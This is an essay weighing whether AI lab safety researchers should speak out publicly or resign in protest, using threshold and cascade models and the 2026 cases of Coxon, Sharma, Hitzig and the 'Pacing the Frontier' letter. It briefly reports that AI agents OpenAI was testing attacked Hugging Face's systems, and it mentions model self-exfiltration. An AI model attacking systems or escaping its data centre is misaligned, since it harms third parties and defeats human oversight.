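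Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a good example in *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), an essay that draws on Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. In 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they couldn't find out whether the others agreed, because meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticizing the military command. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, where the officers discovered that they could count on one another. The meetings ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

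Lab staff can meet whenever they like, and a post on a company's internal channels can reach thousands of colleagues. Speaking up internally may therefore be enough to create common knowledge within one lab, and Nanda recommends it for changing minds there. But a halt would have to include both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and people at Google DeepMind don't read OpenAI's internal memos.

In reply to the appeal, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote, with about 70 per cent confidence, that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way and could be relied on to act on it, but did not believe that they would. That may be correct. But if staff at those labs believe the same about Anthropic, each group is staying partly because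 it has never heard from the other.

Legislators are the other audience. Soares told Nanda that there is a huge difference between a lab saying that the risks are large and a lab saying that it is only racing because others are, and would like the government to stop everyone. He said several elected officials had told him they never hear labs say the latter. Buteau had similarly been told that some politicians, on learning that many experts fear extinction, ask whether those experts support stopping or just want more money for their own projects. These are private conversations with unnamed officials, passed on by people who want a halt, so they are weak evidence of how common the reaction is, though the question is an obvious one for a politician to ask.

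Soares thinks the case for speaking holds even if a halt isn't achievable. He expects governments that understand the danger to behave somewhat more sensibly in many ways that nobody can predict, even if they never sign a treaty. If he is right, Nanda's doubts about the politics of a ban make a public statement less valuable but not worthless.

### Thresholds and cascades

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave the standard explanation of how one person's statement could lead to another's. He supposed that each member of a group has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. In his main example, a riot, an instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while a respectable citizen with a lot to lose may wait until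 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd has joined.

Suppose ten researchers at a lab all privately want a halt, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak publicly before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just taken out a mortgage, only the first speaks, because each of the other nine now needs at least two people to have spoken. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter's own version had 100 people, and the same small change reduced the number who acted from 100 to one.

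An outsider would see a revolt in the first lab, and one radical among nine apparently contented colleagues in the second. Nine of the ten people are identical in both labs, so the number who speak can be a very poor guide to the number who agree with them.

The example also explains why Bagiński and Buteau want labs to promise not to retaliate. If a believable promise lowered the threshold of each of the nine silent researchers by one, the chain would be complete again and all ten would speak. But if a well-publicized dismissal raised the threshold of everyone in the first lab by one, nobody would have a threshold of zero, so nobody could be the first to speak and all would stay silent.

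Real people are less predictable than this, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes a group less sensitive to accidents in its composition. Suppose that in the second lab, the researcher whose threshold is 7 gets carried away in an interview and says what she thinks. Two people have now spoken, so the two who were waiting for two speak as well, and the rest follow. Seven others will then have spoken, enough to meet her own threshold, so she has no reason to regret the interview. If each of the nine silent researchers has a one-in-twenty chance of such a lapse in any month, the chance that at least one of them lapses is about 37 per cent a month and over 99 per cent within a year.

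The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain how public opinion can change suddenly. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which Ngo's essay also discusses, he argued that people often express opinions they don't hold to fit in with those around them. He called this preference falsification. An unpopular policy can survive for years because each of its opponents thinks few others share their view, and can then collapse quickly once they learn that many do. Kuran cites a study from the 1970s in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured segregation but as many as 47 per cent believed that most white Americans did.

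Strictly speaking, a researcher who keeps quiet is withholding her preference rather than falsifying it. But she comes close to falsifying it if she gives a cheerful interview about her lab's safety work while thinking that the lab should not exist.

Kuran's theory would explain the silence of safety-minded staff if many of them secretly wanted a halt, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. In a comment on another forum post, Ngo also doubted that lessons from protest against authoritarian regimes apply to AI companies, because those protesters face violence and speaking out is much easier when the other side can't use it. That should encourage anyone thinking of going first, but it also makes it a little harder to believe that fear alone is keeping many staff quiet.

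Ngo also objects that the model gives people only two choices, when most are noncommittal, and treats everyone as equally influential. At a lab, a junior researcher probably cares less about how many people have spoken than about whether her own manager has. Soares guessed that even 12 respected people at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say. He also guessed that this would be easier than starting with legislators, who can dismiss the warning by saying that the labs obviously don't believe it themselves. He offered no evidence for the number 12, but if some people have that much more influence than others, who speaks first matters more than how many are waiting to speak.

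### What silence does to the employee and her friends

Bagiński and Buteau also worry about how the job affects a researcher's judgment. She joins to steer the company, but her job gradually limits what she can do. Staying seems reasonable at each step, until all that remains of her ambitious plan is the belief that someone worse would replace her if she left. She may have changed her beliefs to suit her situation, or kept them but stopped acting on them. Bagiński and Buteau suggest that before joining, she ask herself how surprised she would be to learn that she later quit with regret, or settled in comfortably and pushed for change much less than she intended.

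They admit that she is exposed to this pressure whether or not she speaks publicly. But if she has put her views on record, she and her friends can notice when those views drift. They go further and claim, without evidence, that silence "nearly guarantees" some corruption. A researcher who becomes less worried after two years at a lab might have been captured, or might have seen tests that reassured her, and her friends couldn't tell which from a public statement she made in her first week. The statement could even make an honest change of mind more embarrassing.

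Bagiński and Buteau's remaining reason is that an employee's silence affects the people around her. If it is respectable to join a lab and say nothing, on the understanding that one is secretly working for safety, then anyone who wants an interesting, well-paid job can claim to be doing the same, and the sincere employees make the insincere ones harder to identify. They therefore want the community to treat public speech as a test of sincerity, since it requires some personal sacrifice.

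Speaking publicly is an imperfect test of whether staff are sincere about safety. Suppose that 100 recruits say they are joining to make AI safer, and 60 of them mean it. Half of the sincere recruits speak out publicly, and so do a tenth of the others. That makes 34 speakers, of whom 30 are sincere, and 66 silent recruits, of whom another 30 are sincere. The probability that a silent recruit is sincere is therefore 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for all recruits. Silence is a reason for some doubt, but anyone who assumed that all the silent recruits were insincere would be wrong about nearly half of them.

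If the campaign succeeded, more people speaking would help build common knowledge, but speaking would also become a weaker test of sincerity. Bagiński and Buteau want staff to keep the personal consequences of speaking as small as possible, and they want the community to praise those who speak. With those changes, perhaps 50 of the sincere would speak and 30 of the others. A speaker would then be sincere with a probability of about 63 per cent, hardly higher than before she spoke. An ambitious engineer could denounce the race, receive the praise, keep his salary, and hide his ambition better than he could by staying silent.

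### The condition on interviews

Nanda and Soares disagreed most sharply about podcasts and newspapers. Soares thinks that safety researchers sound cheerful and optimistic in most interviews, with none of the horror that even a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity warrants, and that listeners therefore conclude the scientists have things under control. He would like researchers who think the race is mad to say so briefly, in a friendly tone, before moving on to the technical conversation.

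Nanda explained why speaking publicly while employed is difficult. He said that a large company lets employees talk to the press only if it trusts them not to give a journalist a headline about what one of its safety researchers has admitted. Podcasts are harder still, because communications departments often insist on the right to edit them, and hosts usually want to interview other people from the company later. Employees can get round this with technical language, for example by saying "self-exfiltration" rather than that the model escapes from the data centre. Nanda tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He conceded that someone who took his long interview as his full opinion might draw false conclusions, which he called a real downside but thought worth accepting.

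He didn't think a researcher would lose her job over a frank passing remark. He thought she would probably lose her permission to give interviews, perhaps after a warning. The company might fire her if she repeatedly ignored instructions and said inflammatory things on prominent podcasts, but he wasn't confident of that, especially in Europe, where it is hard to dismiss people. He thought any large, cautious company would behave this way, and he didn't see it as a sign that the company was making unsafe decisions.

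Soares argued that if a researcher may discuss her safety work only on condition that she never calls the AI race reckless, her interviews mislead the public whatever she says in them. He didn't accept that her opinion of the race was like an employee's views on an unrelated political question, because companies cite safety research to justify continuing to build the technology. In his view, a lab that punished her for such a remark would be using her for "alignmentwashing" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and she could probably do more good elsewhere.

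Nanda is right that the condition is normal, but Soares's complaint doesn't depend on it being unusual. Suppose ten researchers at a lab give interviews, and six of them think the race is reckless. Three say so and lose permission to speak. The other seven never mention it. All seven may be truthful, yet someone who listened to them would conclude that safety researchers don't object to the race, when six of the original ten did. Audiences probably should assume, as Nanda advises, that company speakers are holding something back, but they can't tell how much.

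Nanda's account also makes the penalty, losing permission to give interviews, look small, because he said that media work was only a small part of his impact. If a researcher does 10 units of good at the lab, half a unit of it through interviews, she would lose that half unit, so a statement that did more good than that would be worth making. She could still post her opinions online, which Nanda thinks companies mind much less than unauthorized interviews. The case for saying nothing in an interview therefore depends mostly on his other worry, that managers would come to think worse of safety researchers in general.

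Soares suggested that the researcher could find out by objecting to the first warning and explaining why this subject is different. He thought a company like Google might issue that warning out of bureaucratic habit, without anyone senior having considered the matter. Either the company would agree, and her colleagues could speak more freely, or it would refuse, and everyone would know its position. This would probably go better for someone the company badly wants to keep than for a new employee, who might get only a refusal.

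Ngo sided with Soares, though he had once held Nanda's view. He recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he was at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind, but in hindsight he often couldn't identify anything concrete he should have feared. Even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He later resigned, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that he told colleagues it had become harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

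This is one man's recollection, offered in support of a conclusion he reached later. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that researchers simply weigh the value of speaking against what they could lose, since a man who doesn't mind losing his job should have little to fear from dismissal. Ngo thinks that most people at a company who worry about bad publicity have no strong view of the remark itself and are watching how everyone else reacts. If so, a researcher may be much more reluctant to speak than the likely punishment justifies. He suggests looking for things to say that would make firing her plainly unjust, so that the punishment would help her cause.

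### Disagreement, pressure and bad timing

Many lab employees don't want a halt. One OpenAI employee who works on capabilities replied that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades were tiny. This person felt good about speeding up the technology and would oppose a ban or pause on AI in general, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another commenter rejected the case for a ban or pause but thought labs should let employees argue for one.

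Bagiński and Buteau were not asking such people to pretend. But outsiders can't see who privately wants a halt, so the suspicion Bagiński and Buteau recommend would also fall on people who honestly oppose one. It would be fairer to ask all safety-minded employees to say what they think, whatever it is. The result might disappoint campaigners, because if staff were evenly divided, legislators would learn that, and the hidden majority that a cascade needs would not exist.

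Even a frank statement can be ambiguous. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Supporters of the appeal were delighted. Nanda thought the words were so mild that someone who wanted the labs to keep racing could agree with them, though he knew that Gao's own views were stronger. Another reader took them as support for stopping the race even if that required substantial sacrifices. A legislator's assistant is unlikely to understand what Gao was asking for when people who follow the subject closely can't agree on it.

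Pressure to speak could also become pressure to exaggerate. One commenter predicted that once safety researchers were expected to take this stance, their peers would push them into more extreme versions of it. Others thought this was a distant worry, since researchers are now under pressure to stay quiet. Kuran's history gives a reason to take it seriously. He thought that when white Americans stopped defending segregation in public, many began to hide other opinions about race for fear of seeming racist. Macy and Evtushenko studied how collective action can take off even when the group has little interest in the outcome. The last researcher in a chain of ten may speak because nine others have, whatever she believes, and a legislator who suspects this will give her statement less weight.

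One critic went further and called the recommended suspicion a threat by proxy. Buteau answered that someone who takes all the pizza at a conference gets dirty looks and a reputation, but nobody has threatened him. Buteau also didn't think he owed everyone his full respect. His answer is reasonable up to a point, but an employee who reads that her friends will think less of her unless she makes a particular statement has an incentive to make it, whether or not that counts as a threat.

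Another worry is crying wolf, which led the signatory of the 2023 pause letter to think its call for a pause premature. Buteau answered that an expert can say a coordinated halt would be much better than the race without saying it should begin this year. He pointed to a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by many experts, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It set no deadline, so a year without a catastrophe didn't discredit it, and campaigners can still show it to a sceptical politician.

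A conditional statement would deal with much of this objection. A researcher could say she would support a halt if the other leading labs were bound by it too, and name the evidence that would convince her the time had come. She could say this alone or in a joint letter, as lab staff did in July 2026. Either way, she would not use up the public's patience on a pause she thinks should come later.

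## The case for leaving and saying why

A researcher can say she would support a binding halt without accusing anyone. Her managers will mind much more if she says her own company released its last model recklessly. People who favour noisy exit think the best way to make that accusation is to resign and give the release as the reason.

One argument for leaving and saying why is that people who resign give up a salary, work they probably enjoy and perhaps some unvested shares, so listeners have grounds for thinking they mean what they say. Suppose an engineer loses nothing by giving a frightening interview and gains attention that he values at 1 unit. He may do it even if he privately thinks the danger is slight, and his listeners can't tell. If resigning means giving up what he values at 5 units, he won't resign for that attention. A colleague who would give up the same amount, but who thinks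 her resignation might help prevent a catastrophe and values that chance at 8 units, will still resign.

Giving up a lot to resign is evidence only that someone is sincere. People have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and a legislator can't tell from a resignation whether the models are dangerous. A researcher whose shares have vested and who has a good offer from a rival may also lose very little by leaving, and outsiders seldom know enough about her finances to judge.

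A resignation is also harder to dismiss as marketing. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. Any alarming remark from a current employee falls under that suspicion, even if it is sincere. The suspicion is less plausible when the speaker has just stopped earning money from the company.

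A former employee can also call the race reckless without anyone's permission, unless she has signed an agreement that restricts what she can say. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, once forbade departing employees to criticize the company. The researchers Nanda described need the trust of a communications department to keep giving interviews.

Senior government officials have long had the same option, and few have taken it. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied several hundred people who resigned from high posts in the American federal government between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly when they left. Those who did seldom held comparable office again, whereas British ministers who resigned over policy often returned to government.

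This doesn't mean that fewer than one in ten unhappy officials spoke out, because many of those who left quietly had nothing to protest about. A count of resignations can't separate them from those who kept quiet about a serious disagreement. Still, the penalty probably helps explain why protest was so rare. It may be milder for AI researchers, who have several possible employers, than for American officials, who need a president's goodwill to run a department again.

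### When leaving is the only way to speak

Worried staff can say much of what they want to say without resigning. A researcher can warn that AI might kill everyone, or call for a stricter law, and have a fair chance of keeping her job. She needs to leave only to criticize her employer's own decisions, and not always then.

Before an employee leaves and says why, she should have tried arguing inside the company or have good reason to think it can't work. George Ball could easily get a hearing on Vietnam, but his colleagues had learned to discount whatever he said, so another hearing was worth little to him. Arguing inside is just as futile if nobody she can reach has the power to grant what she wants.

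The case for leaving also depends on her probably losing the job, or at least whatever makes it worth having, if she speaks publicly while employed. In the simple decision model, this means d is close to 1. If speaking would end her influence anyway, she might as well leave and start on the work she would do elsewhere.

She could instead speak first and let the company dismiss her, which Nanda thinks would make her a martyr. But the company might then give its own reason, or none, whereas if she resigns first, she can choose the date and give the reason herself. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, was asked about a report that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer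 said she wasn't involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was why they were fired. Dwyer added that OpenAI's policies protect staff who report safety concerns. A council member couldn't tell from this whether the company had punished the researchers for raising a warning or for breaching security.

Finally, she must be contractually free to talk after she leaves. If a contract stops her, Q (the value of a leaver's public statement) falls towards zero, and outsiders learn only that she has left.

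Even when all of these conditions hold, she may do more good by saying nothing. The conditions show only that she can't make the complaint without leaving. The complaint may still not be worth more than the influence she would give up, as in the first row of the earlier table.

### What Sharma and Hitzig disclosed

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Two of the people who left made noisy exits, and one told the public much more than the other.

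Mrinank Sharma had led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, where his work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He published the two-page letter he had shared with his team. It said that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of interconnected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society, and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." He did not name any decision that these pressures had affected. Gizmodo said in *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* that it was hard to tell what his concern was, and made fun of his plans to explore a poetry degree and practise "courageous speech."

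Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the *New York Times* that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an unprecedented record of their private thoughts, and that OpenAI was following the same path as Facebook. The company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew reports that Hitzig expected OpenAI to abandon those promises eventually, because it was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules.

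Hitzig's article contained no secret that anyone reported, but outsiders could act on it. OpenAI had announced the ads and made the promises in public, so researchers could test whether the answers changed, and regulators could ask what would happen if they did. Sharma's reference to pressure may have described something more serious, but outsiders had no way to find out. He could have published most of his letter, including the statement that the world was in peril, without resigning from Anthropic. The sentence about pressures inside the company was the one that would have been awkward to publish while he worked there, and it most needed an example.

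Hitzig wrote about an advertising policy, not catastrophe. The public can see such a policy, so it is easier to be specific about than the training of an unreleased model. A safety researcher who wants to be equally concrete will often have to choose between a minor public fact and an important one she has promised to keep confidential.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Seven months later, another departure from Anthropic drew far more attention than either of these. Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He was not prominent in AI safety. Friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and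 he had hardly any online presence.

In May 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there, but decided even this "felt like being complicit in the race." He says he made up his mind alone and then sought advice. The people he met before leaving included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier and who told him he was right to go.

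He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, in a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* mostly reproduces. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he accused of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get there first because no rival would behave responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that a private company had no business taking. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions."

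By the next day, the first post had more than 115 million views. Coxon then told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He had been there for four months, and employees had to stay for six. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Mills contrasts him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

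The claim about his equity is his own, but a former employer could easily contradict it. A suspicious reader might point out that damage to Anthropic could help its rival OpenAI, in which he still held shares. But he had attacked OpenAI in the same sentence, and those shares would probably lose value too if his campaign for a slowdown succeeded.

People still questioned his motives after his sacrifice. AI enthusiasts had a new theory that his exit was part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Non-profit researchers who had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his posts, and some of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation. That is consistent with a plot, but one would expect the same if people who already agreed with him were delighted to find a new ally.

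Coxon rejects the word whistleblower because, in his view, he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say to one another. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore a judgment about taking part in the race at all, and readers who already think somebody careful should be in it get no new facts that might change their minds.

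The thread contained one piece of inside information, about his colleagues. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately." Outsiders could not have learned that from the companies' reports. He gave no names, so the public had to take his word for it unless some of those people confirmed it.

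His case only partly meets the conditions for leaving. He had tried arguing inside the company, but four months is a short time in which to conclude that it won't listen. Still, he wanted Anthropic to stop racing, which his own managers could hardly have granted. He didn't have to leave to warn about extinction, as two of his colleagues soon showed. His accusation that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly is much harder to imagine from someone who planned to stay.

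### Who is left to object

Critics of noisy exit say that it removes the people who would have objected to the next bad decision. Suppose four people working on a release would oppose rushing it, and the managers will delay it if at least three object. If one objector resigns, the other three still get their delay. If a second resigns, the managers go ahead. The effect of each resignation depends on how many objectors remain, even if the two women who left had the same reasons and were equally talented.

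This objection has little force against Coxon. He trained models, he had been at Anthropic for a few months, and nobody has suggested that he was holding back a reckless release. He had very little influence to lose, and by leaving he also stopped helping to build the thing he feared. The objection is much stronger when the person leaving runs a safety team and can delay a launch, because the company may replace her with someone who worries less.

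Critics also say that a person can resign only once. Afterwards she can no longer threaten to leave, or resign in protest if something worse happens. The attention a resignation gets also depends partly on lucky timing, which is hard to plan. Sharma and Hitzig left five months before the attack on Hugging Face, when fewer people were ready to listen. Coxon left two months after it, and the Hindustan Times profile describes him as having lit a match to a growing pile of worrying events.

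People who leave can keep speaking publicly, though. Four weeks after he resigned, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that other people who had recently left the labs also described a reckless culture.

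Izaguirre also notes that, within days of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon may not deserve the credit, because OpenAI, at least, was already moving in that direction. Its chief executive had called the technology's progress frightening a few days before Coxon resigned, and its chief scientist had come out in favour of slowing down two days before the resignation.

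### Departures that make others speak

Whether an exit weakens the opposition inside depends largely on how it affects the people who stay. Hirschman was pessimistic about this for a long time. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he drew on anthropologists' accounts of small societies in Brazil and Africa where unhappy members could move away. Among the Kayapó of central Brazil, the loser of a formal duel had to leave the village. He thought people who habitually settled disputes by leaving were unlikely to develop much of a habit of arguing things out.

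He also doubted that a group learned much from losing someone after a quarrel, because the winners probably thought "good riddance." He expected a group to try harder to improve when its members were leaving for a better-run one. By that reasoning, a lab's managers might worry more about a researcher who moves to a competitor than about one who leaves to study poetry, even if the second has the more serious complaint.

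Hirschman changed his mind because of East Germany, as he explained in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). The country's earlier history had fit his old theory. Millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the government later expelled prominent critics, and opposition at home remained weak. Then, in the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of people escaped through Hungary or crowded into West German embassies, yet protest inside the country grew. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and soon others shouted that they were staying. The government opened the Wall that November.

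Hirschman's explanation was that leaving had become a public act. Neighbours learn little when people leave one at a time and in secret, but when thousands leave together on television, they discover how many others are unhappy and see that the government can't prevent people from leaving. The mass departures also shook fairly loyal citizens who didn't want to emigrate, and they began to demand a country worth staying in.

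Something a little like this happened at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, answered Coxon's thread in public. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. (Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* has him replying within minutes, while Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dates the reply to the following day.)

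Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, also posted in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing against less responsible developers. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down." He said he stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

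Both men were responding to Coxon, so his exit seems to have prompted them to speak when they did. They also confirmed the one claim in his thread that outsiders couldn't check, that people inside the companies are privately afraid. This also helped Coxon. According to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, his post gained attention after Hubinger, the more senior of the two, said it was correct.

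Unlike the crowds in Leipzig, who were protesting against their government, Hubinger and Marks did not protest against Anthropic. They agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not repeat his charge that the company was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger soon added that he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's own risk report says, and that his worry was superintelligence. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that post. Agreeing with Coxon about the danger also put the two men close to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

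I also doubt that Coxon broke a silence. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. One departure and two replies, among people who had already begun to speak, are a weak basis for comparison with a mass flight. I think the episode supports a modest version of Hirschman's later view, in which a conspicuous exit gives those who stay an occasion to be franker than usual. It would fit the East German pattern better if staff had then demanded something specific that Anthropic's managers didn't want to give.

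The episode does count against advising everyone who is worried to leave. Coxon was free to accuse the company, but he could no longer speak as one of its senior safety researchers about what they believed that week. Hubinger and Marks could, and if they had resigned in the spring, his claim about private fear would have rested on the word of one young man.

### What a leaver can still tell

People who resign no longer need their employer's permission to give interviews, but they usually still have a duty of confidentiality. A former employee who knows that testers got six days instead of six weeks may be no freer to say so than she was before she left. Leaving therefore helps people criticize a company much more than it helps them disclose facts that outsiders can check. VandeHei and Allen took the warnings of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks seriously, but told their readers that such vague statements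 were impossible to validate.

Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly. If half of what she knows about her old lab's models and procedures stops being true every six months, a quarter of it is still accurate after a year and a sixteenth after two. The company can then reply that it has changed since she left, and she can't tell on her own whether it has. She may be able to ask former colleagues, but that puts their jobs at risk.

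What a leaver offers the public therefore tends to change with time. At the New York hearing, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned of dangerous scenarios they thought an AI arms race could lead to. Coxon, who had left only a month earlier, was already giving policy advice. He told the council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that frontier development had to slow down. He may well be right, but an expert who had never worked at a lab could have said the same. A leaver whose message depends on what she saw inside should say as much of it as she lawfully can in the first few months.

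## How silent safety staff are, and what their silence shows

When Coxon wrote in September 2026 that people at the labs were expressing their fear in private, more than a thousand lab employees had already signed a public warning. Current staff say a lot in public about the dangers of AI in general, but much less about what their own companies are doing. Those who reveal something a company wants to keep secret usually do it anonymously.

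### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was a short open letter warning about the speed of AI progress. Its signers wrote that AI could make the world dramatically better, though nothing guarantees it, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building better ones. It is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The signers saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems. Society might therefore need to slow AI development to gain time to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the American government to support international work on technical and political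 ways to control how fast automated AI research advances.

By 28 July, the day of publication, 1,134 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and four of its other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and the Google vice-president responsible for AI safety.

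Another blogger, thezvi, admired the drafting in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and thought a stronger letter would have lost signatures. The signers ask governments to prepare to slow AI down, without saying they should do it now. "Pacing" also sounds milder than a pause or a shutdown, and the text doesn't say explicitly that the danger might include human extinction. A person could sign it while believing development should continue at full speed for years.

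Some signers had serious doubts even about this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become sprawling. Others went well beyond the text. Leo Gao, whose mild forum statement had puzzled Nanda the year before, now wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. When the letter had 1,171 signers, its website carried only 76 personal comments, about one for every 15 signers. All outsiders know about the views of most of the others is that they could accept three cautious paragraphs.

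Signing was also fairly safe. On the day of publication, OpenAI said it agreed that AI development might need pacing, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet responded. About 86 per cent of the 1,324 signers had signed by that day, so most can't have waited for these statements, but they may well have known that their leaders approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), and Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter himself, so employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer. The atmosphere had been very different in 2024, when six of the 13 current and former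 staff who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, as The Hill reported.

It is hard to say what share of the workforce signed, because it isn't clear which employees to count. Some signers work at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, while Google and Meta employ large numbers of people who have nothing to do with frontier models. No reliable count of frontier AI staff seems to exist. To use two invented totals, the 1,324 signers would be about 13 per cent of 10,000 eligible people, or about 4 per cent of 30,000. The share of safety staff who signed is even harder to estimate, because many signers give their job only as "member of technical staff" or name just the company.

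Still, *Pacing the Frontier* shows that lab employees as a group are not silent in public about the danger. This is a large change from 2023, when one person who checked the early signatures on that year's pause letter found seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind and probably none from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the requests in the two letters were different. In 2025, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees joined a call for everything to stop. More than 1,250 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they weren't calling for a stop, so his guess may still be right.

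### Stronger policies, criticism and disclosures

Far fewer current employees have publicly supported a policy that goes well beyond their company's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Someone who looked for lab staff among them found "several" from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few more employees supported a moratorium in replies to Bagiński and Buteau's appeal, including the Anthropic employee who favoured one lasting decades.

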